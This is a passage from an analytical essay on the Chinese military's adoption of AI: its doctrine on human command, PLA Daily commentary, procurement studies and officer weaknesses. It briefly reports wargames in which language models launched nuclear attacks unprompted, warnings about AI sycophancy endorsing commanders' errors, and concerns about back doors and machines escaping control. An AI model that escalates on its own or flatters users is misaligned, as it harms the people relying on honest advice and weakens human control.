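The researchers whom Iida cites as wanting AI to command air defence, Yuan Yun and two co-authors, had already made this distinction in April 2019. They divided command into three levels:

- In tactical actions, including missile and network defence as well as air defence, AI systems should have command authority.
- In planning a campaign, commanders could hand over part of the work, such as choosing targets and allocating resources.
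- In strategy, people should keep control of when fighting starts and ends and of weapons that can cause mass casualties.

Even at the tactical level, they wanted direct human command over politically sensitive actions. That exception could be broad. Shooting down an aircraft over the Taiwan Strait would be a tactical decision made in seconds, but also one of the most politically sensitive acts a Chinese officer could commit. The December 2024 writer took the opposite view of the same example, pointing out that even autonomous missile defence typically leaves the final decision to human operators.

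A minority of writers expects machines to take over more completely. Li Minghai wrote in PLA Daily in January 2019 that neural networks might eventually make strategic decisions with no human involvement. In the 2023 articles that Takagi surveyed, some writers predicted that AI would first improve human decisions, then draft whole operational plans, and finally dominate decision-making in battle. They cited high scores on the American bar exam as a sign that AI could surpass most commanders. They also cited AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself and beat the version of AlphaGo that had learned from people. Neither example is close to war, because Go has fixed rules and a board that both players can see in full, and a bar exam has no opponent trying to corrupt the questions. But the minority's argument doesn't require AI to have better judgment than a human commander, since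 a wiser commander may still lose if the enemy's machines decide in seconds.

### The articles of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University described a dilemma posed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They argue that AGI loses much of its value as a deterrent if commanders refuse to let it fire weapons, but that allowing it to do so gives machines control over human lives. They cite wargame research in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral posture.

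Rong and Hu also reject the hope that better prediction will prevent wars. AGI might correct some of the misjudgements that lead to war, but it might also make leaders overconfident, and if it favours the attacker, each side has a reason to strike first. They conclude that AI must remain under human control. Earlier in the article, however, they cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he has never seen something more intelligent controlled by something less intelligent, and they offer no answer to it. The translator found no follow-up to the article in the Chinese military's writing, which turned to more practical matters.

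On 23 April 2026 PLA Daily called the American and Israeli campaign in Iran a "turning point", the first in which AI had been part of the entire cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning and assessing results. Liu (2026) reports in *China's military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"* that the commentary urged the PLA to integrate AI faster. It recommended software that generates several battle plans with numerical comparisons, munitions that find their own targets despite jamming, and swarms that manoeuvre by themselves. It also told the PLA to keep to the "human-in-the-loop" principle, but did not explain how a person would stay in the loop when a munition is jammed.

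Six weeks earlier, the defence ministry had treated the same campaign as a warning. Asked on 11 March about the American military's use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, spokesman Jiang Bin said that giving algorithms power over life and death erodes the ethics of war. The two statements are formally compatible, since both keep people in charge, but they had different audiences, and the one for soldiers focused on what the technology had achieved.

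In June a writer in PLA Daily warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. A model may endorse an obvious error if the user seems to favour it. The writer called this a "severe threat" to command, according to Liu in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. A commander's final say is a useful check only if the advice is independent. If an officer leans toward an attack and the software plays down the alternatives, he has formally made the decision but has only heard his own view repeated.

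In August, Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao described another weakness in PLA Daily. Writing about military AI agents, which can pursue a task with some independence, they warned that commanders who rely on them may lose their own skills, so that the army's fighting power would plummet if the system failed. They also conceded that nobody has settled who is responsible when an agent decides to kill. This complicates the newspaper's usual argument that humans should have authority because they bear responsibility. They recommend ethical rules, a clear division of responsibility and better training for commanders. They say holding back would be worse, and compare it to refusing to eat for fear of choking.

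PLA Daily's theory articles from October differ on whether military rules or technology should come first. One is titled "Military rules before algorithms", while another opens with an Engels quotation that puts technology first. By 17 November, the newspaper had also published an article on using AI to turn military theory into practice.

Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng made the most careful attempt to reconcile human command with speed, in PLA Daily on 12 November. They write that people now approve actions step by step, will later supervise and intervene when necessary, and may eventually be outside the loop altogether. Commanders would set the rules of engagement and the limits of each system's authority in advance, and many "micro-decision centres" would then act on those rules by themselves. They still call the human the "final arbiter", and want human checkpoints in the decision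 chain and an automatic handover to a person whenever the system's confidence is low.

This keeps the phrase but changes its meaning. A commander who approves each strike and one who wrote the rules last month both have the final say in some sense, but only the first can stop a particular strike. The two would be hard to distinguish with a keyword search, so Lim's count could keep rising even as commanders made fewer decisions. Low confidence is also a weaker safeguard than it looks, because an enemy's deception may cause a model to give wrong answers with high confidence.

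PLA Daily articles defend commanders' authority more than their experience. Lim reads them as a defence of experienced commanders, which matters for his argument about Xi's purges. Yet on 25 November Zhang Xicheng complained in the newspaper that some units with new equipment still plan operations by old experience and habits, using intelligentized platforms with the thinking of mechanized war. He wants officers who understand algorithms as well as tactics, and warns that advanced equipment without connected data and trained people amounts to scattered "technological ornaments".

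## What the PLA has bought and what holds it back

In complaining about "technological ornaments", Zhang Xicheng assumes that some units already have the equipment. It is hard to establish how many do, and Xi set no target in 2017 for measuring acceleration. Acceleration could mean more money, more contracts, more systems in service or more units trained to use them. Growth in the number of trained units would be the best evidence of fighting power, but the PLA publishes far less about what its brigades can do than about its budget and purchases.

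### Money

On 10 March 2026 Zhang Xiaogang, spokesman for the military's delegation to China's legislature, listed four purposes for that year's increase in defence spending. One was the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Guo reported in Global Times that no earlier budget statement had included intelligentization. The other purposes were joint operations and new types of combat forces; weapons research and logistics; and political discipline, training and personnel policy.

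Zhang gave no sum for any of the four headings. The first also covers vehicles and data links, so a sum for it would not have shown spending on AI alone. The PLA was buying AI systems well before March 2026, so the statement may reflect a change in how the PLA describes its spending more than a change in what it buys.

In the same report, the commentator Zhang Junshe said that intelligentization has only just started. He said the new types of forces need more equipment, because a few pieces cannot make up a fighting system. They also need to hold exercises that prepare them for combat and to work with one another. Zhang was there to praise the budget, which makes his caution more believable, although "just started" is also a convenient argument for more funding.

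Guo cites as signs of progress the unmanned equipment in recent exercises and a short AI video that the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, released during its "Justice Mission-2025" exercise in December 2025. The video showed unmanned systems operating in the air, on land, and on and under the water. It illustrated what such a force might do and did not record an actual trial.

### Contracts

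The best figures on purchases come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) gathered 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They counted contracts for anything that supports AI-enabled or autonomous technology, including language models, driverless vehicles, virtual reality, logistics software and factory robots.

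Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that give a value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military, so the contracts in the collection account for about a thousandth of that. The true share is certainly higher, because the collection contains no secret contracts. McFaul and colleagues also point out that a company may bid for a small public job in the hope of winning larger ones that the PLA never advertises.

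The collection has a gap in early 2023, so the fairest comparison uses May to December of each year. The number of awards rose by about a fifth, from 1,039 to 1,249, and their total value rose by 12.5 per cent, to $183.2 million. This is acceleration in the sense that the PLA bought more, but the data cover only two years and start more than five years after Xi's speech. Some of the growth may also come from suppliers and officers calling things "intelligent" that the PLA would have bought anyway.

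The Party has long wanted the PLA to draw on civilian industry, a policy called military-civil fusion, because the state-owned arms companies have a reputation for inefficiency. McFaul and colleagues found 1,560 contract winners and examined the 338 that had won at least twice. Nearly three-quarters of these were companies that report no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutes.

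Eleven of the fifteen organizations with the most awards were still old suppliers, either state-owned companies or research institutes tied to the defence sector. Among the state-owned companies, the biggest winners were China Electronics Technology Group, the space and missile group CASC and the arms maker NORINCO. The researchers relied on companies' own statements about their ownership, and they expect that many of the newcomers have hidden or informal ties to the state. They don't claim that military-civil fusion caused the change. Still, the PLA can get civilian AI faster by buying from hundreds of young technology companies than by waiting for the arms industry to copy it.

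For what the PLA wants to do with AI, requests are more useful than awards because they describe the product. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 requests from the same two years, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. The requests include these:

| Purpose | What the PLA asked for |
| --- | --- |
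| Command | A system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles |
| Forecasting | Software that predicts how political events will develop, using news and other open sources |
| Undersea warfare | Models that recognise submarines and other underwater targets from sonar |
| Space | Algorithms that work out a satellite's orbit and orientation |
| Influence | A library of material for faking video and sound, drawing on text in at least ten languages |
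| Base security | Cameras that identify a face turned 60 degrees away with up to 97 per cent accuracy |

Most of the targeting requests concern finding, locating and tracking a target, and a few are for software to assess the damage after a strike. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, and many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. They take this as a sign that the PLA is trying out prototypes and doesn't expect all of them to work.

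A request shows what an office wanted. Before a brigade can use the product, a company has to win the contract and build what was requested, the PLA has to test and accept it, and crews have to train with it. A project can fail at any of these stages. A contract shows only that a company was chosen to build the product. The PLA doesn't publish every award, so comparing the 9,000 requests with the 2,857 awards doesn't show that two-thirds of the requests came to nothing. Other researchers would also struggle to check the requests, because they are no longer online and CSET does not cite them individually.

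In March 2026 the same three researchers published *China's AI Arsenal* in Foreign Affairs (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026). It uses thousands of the requests to describe experiments that, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, range from drone swarms and deepfake tools to autonomous decision-making. According to Lim, the researchers argue that intelligentization is further along than most observers assume. The requests support this in the sense that the PLA is experimenting in more fields than outsiders had realised, but they can't show that the forces have working systems, since Probasco and colleagues say they did not measure adoption.

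### Research and systems in use

Research papers come at an earlier stage than contracts, but they give more detail about the problems PLA scientists are trying to solve. Wang and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA links, along with newspaper articles and officers' statements. They found a focus on the "kill chain" (杀伤链), the steps from detecting a target to striking it.

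Gao and Chen, from an air-defence brigade of the Eastern Theatre Command, explain how AI might shorten it. Normally a headquarters decides in advance which unit will strike which target. In their scheme, headquarters would publish a live list of targets, and software would compare what each available weapon could do, estimate the damage and assign the strike, much as a ride-hailing app sends the most suitable driver. This would require every sensor and launcher to share one network, which may be why many of the technical papers are about bandwidth, delays and interference.

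The journals cover each part of the chain: spotting radar jamming, recognising aircraft by how they fly, tracking ships, and guiding a missile in its last seconds. One paper is about predicting what a drone is meant to do, so that a defender doesn't waste a missile on a decoy. Wang and colleagues think AI is much better suited to finding and classifying targets than to deciding what to do about them. They were assessing the models of late 2025, which they considered too brittle for tactical decisions, and newer models may already have made this judgement out of date. But their view fits the procurement requests, where finding and tracking also dominate.

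Evidence of systems in use is thinner and comes mostly from support work. Army, navy and air force units have all reported using AI to manage warehouses. The organizers of the September 2025 military parade, which displayed unmanned forces, used simulation to plan rehearsals and AI to register and monitor the equipment. Wang and colleagues found conceptual discussion of faster decisions in combat and of cooperation between unmanned systems, but no concrete applications.

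In January 2026, Chinese state television showed researchers from the National University of Defense Technology testing a swarm of more than 200 drones under a single operator. The drones flew in formation and divided reconnaissance tasks among themselves. This was more advanced than a paper on algorithms because it used real aircraft, but university researchers ran the test, not a combat unit.

Almost nothing public shows whether ordinary units can use such systems. Many articles discuss using AI to train soldiers, for example in simulators, but that is different from training soldiers to fight with AI. The clearest step is organizational. The PLA created an Information Support Force in April 2024 to run its networks, and in June 2025 it upgraded a college into a university for that force, with courses in subjects such as big data and intelligent vision. The graduates could eventually ease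 a shortage of technical officers. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concluded that outsiders lack the regular, reliable information they need to measure accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces.

Wang and colleagues found little in the journals about escalation, political instability, AI systems acting outside human control or the spread of weapons of mass destruction, all of which Western writers discuss often. They suggest that these may be blind spots. That is probably too strong a claim about Chinese military thinking in general, since PLA Daily has printed warnings about unintended wars and machines escaping control. Engineers writing about missile guidance may leave out escalation simply because it isn't their subject.

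The literature discusses escalation, but often as something another country would cause. Shi Haiming and two colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology warn that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. The same reasoning would apply to a Chinese attack on Taiwan if unmanned weapons reduced the number of Chinese deaths.

### What PLA writers say is missing

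Researchers cite problems with data most often. The PLA has no recent war from which to collect examples for its models. Data for complex air combat are particularly scarce, and underwater, researchers also face the limits of sensors. They propose collecting more data from exercises, standardising measurements, and designing algorithms that can learn from small samples. They also want to generate data by simulation. This would increase the quantity, but a simulated American pilot will behave as Chinese programmers expect, so a model trained on simulated data may be least reliable when real pilots behave differently.

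Writers worry that algorithms may invent answers or contain hidden back doors, and that enemies may feed them false signals or maps. Some fear an "information cocoon", in which a commander sees only the options the software recommends and overlooks intelligence that doesn't fit its patterns. Zeng and Li, cited by Wang and colleagues, expect AI to change the fog of war without removing it. Even in logistics, where the PLA has reported the most progress, Tang Xueqin and two co-authors list unreliable algorithms among the obstacles to using AI to deliver supplies in battle.

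The remaining obstacle is the quality of the PLA's officers. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that the quality of the users decides whether an intelligentized operation succeeds, because they have to ask the right questions and know the limits of the answers. The PLA had a low opinion of many of its officers before AI became a concern. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for those who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Researchers have proposed standard AI courses, a library of worked cases and temporary postings to large civilian projects where officers could practise working with AI.

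*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), an earlier survey, reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focuses on the 59 that discuss barriers to military AI. These articles raise concerns about data, sensors, cyber security, communications in a major war, weak testing and standards, and whether anyone could trust the systems. Many also describe the PLA as behind the American military. Some warn that unreliable AI could start or escalate a war, or fire on its own side. These warnings are another reason to doubt that Chinese experts have overlooked the danger.

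Both reviews include problems with data, communications and reliability, which the PLA had evidently not solved by mid-2025. Officers' ignorance of AI may be a new concern, but the comparison can't establish that because Bresnick deliberately left out personnel problems. He also treated a recommendation to develop a technology as evidence that the PLA lacked it, reasoning that open criticism could harm a writer's career. This is sensible, but he probably counted some routine calls for improvement as admissions of weakness.

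### Access to chips

Computing power gets less attention in these writings, perhaps because the best-known remedy is foreign chips. At least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese military have tried to obtain advanced chips from the American company Nvidia, according to a Bloomberg report retold by the Ukrainian news site Internetua in August 2026. The universities include Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, two of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group with close ties to the arms sector. Probasco and colleagues also found PLA requests for advanced American-designed chips and uses of Chinese language models trained on American hardware.

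In April 2026 CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory used PLA procurement documents to make a national security case for limiting China's access to American computing power. The documents show that military researchers want American chips, but not how many the laboratories received or what the PLA would be unable to do without them. Training a large language model takes thousands of advanced chips, but a program that recognises ships can run on far simpler hardware. The PLA can also adapt a good model that a Chinese company has already trained, at a fraction of the original cost. A chip shortage would therefore hurt the PLA most in large systems that forecast events or draft whole campaigns, and much less in munitions.

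### Whether AI could make up for the officers

Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. According to Lim's summary of their Foreign Affairs article, China's leaders don't fully trust the military chain of command and may look to AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Nouwens suggests that continued corruption among senior officers could prompt China's leaders to seek AI-enabled command as protection against disloyalty.

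The same software would not solve both weakness and disloyalty. Good advice from a decision-support system may help an inexperienced commander fight better, but a disloyal commander can ignore it. The system protects against him only if it makes the decision for him or reports on him. Some of the PLA's requests could be for tools that report on people. One is for an AI tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people, though it isn't clear whether they are soldiers.

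The PLA's own phrase, the "five incapables", is good evidence that it thinks many of its officers are weak. There is much less evidence that it buys AI because Xi distrusts them. Procurement offices, not Xi, issued the requests in 2023 and 2024, before he removed his most senior commanders. The United States, Israel and Ukraine have also adopted decision-support systems, without a comparable purge. The purchases are consistent with distrust, but the PLA would probably have bought much the same systems without it.

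Lim's first objection is that PLA Daily gives the idea almost no support. The newspaper has insisted for years that commanders keep the final say, so replacing them with AI would go against the military's stated position. This is a strong objection to replacing officers but a weak one to assisting them. A nervous colonel who follows the software's plan still gives the order himself, and PLA Daily's position doesn't forbid that. The newspaper also answers to the CMC, so it couldn't stop the CMC's chairman from going further.

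His second objection, which is more serious, is that an officer who has seen his superiors disappear in a purge has a reason to report that his unit is ready when it isn't. A decision-support system that uses that report may recommend an attack with forces that aren't ready. Lim limits the argument to systems that depend on human reporting, such as readiness assessments, supply figures and personnel records. A model that tracks submarines by sonar would be largely unaffected. But inexperienced commanders need the most help with planning, and planning software depends on human reports.

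The CMC acknowledged part of the problem at the end of 2025, when it issued disciplinary regulations warning against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim found that PLA Daily discusses both the quality of AI data and false reporting, but never says that fear of a purge might corrupt the data. He accepts that the omission may show only what the newspaper is allowed to print.

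No public evidence shows that false reports have misled a Chinese AI system. Software might even catch some lies that a general would miss, by comparing a brigade's claimed readiness with its fuel use, repair records and flying hours. Commanders would receive the same false reports without AI, though AI could make them overconfident if its estimates look precise but rest on bad figures. Lim's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI can repair the damage of a purge, but it doesn't show that AI would make the damage worse.

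He also argues that Xi seems willing to leave most seats in the high command empty. The CMC had seven members after the 2022 congress. Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin remained by January 2026, when the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. Zhang Shengmin made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim wrote in August that one plenum would be enough to refill the commission.

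The October plenum did not fill the CMC's vacant seats. Its communiqué announces Zhang Shengmin's promotion to the Politburo but names no new CMC members, and ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) confirms that Zhang was still the only member besides Xi. This supports Lim's view that Xi can tolerate the vacancies, but it isn't evidence of whether he expects AI to fill them. A simpler explanation for the delay is that the Party will choose a new commission at its 2027 congress anyway.

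Xi has been filling posts below the commission. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, but that acting or unconfirmed officers still appeared to hold many other senior posts.
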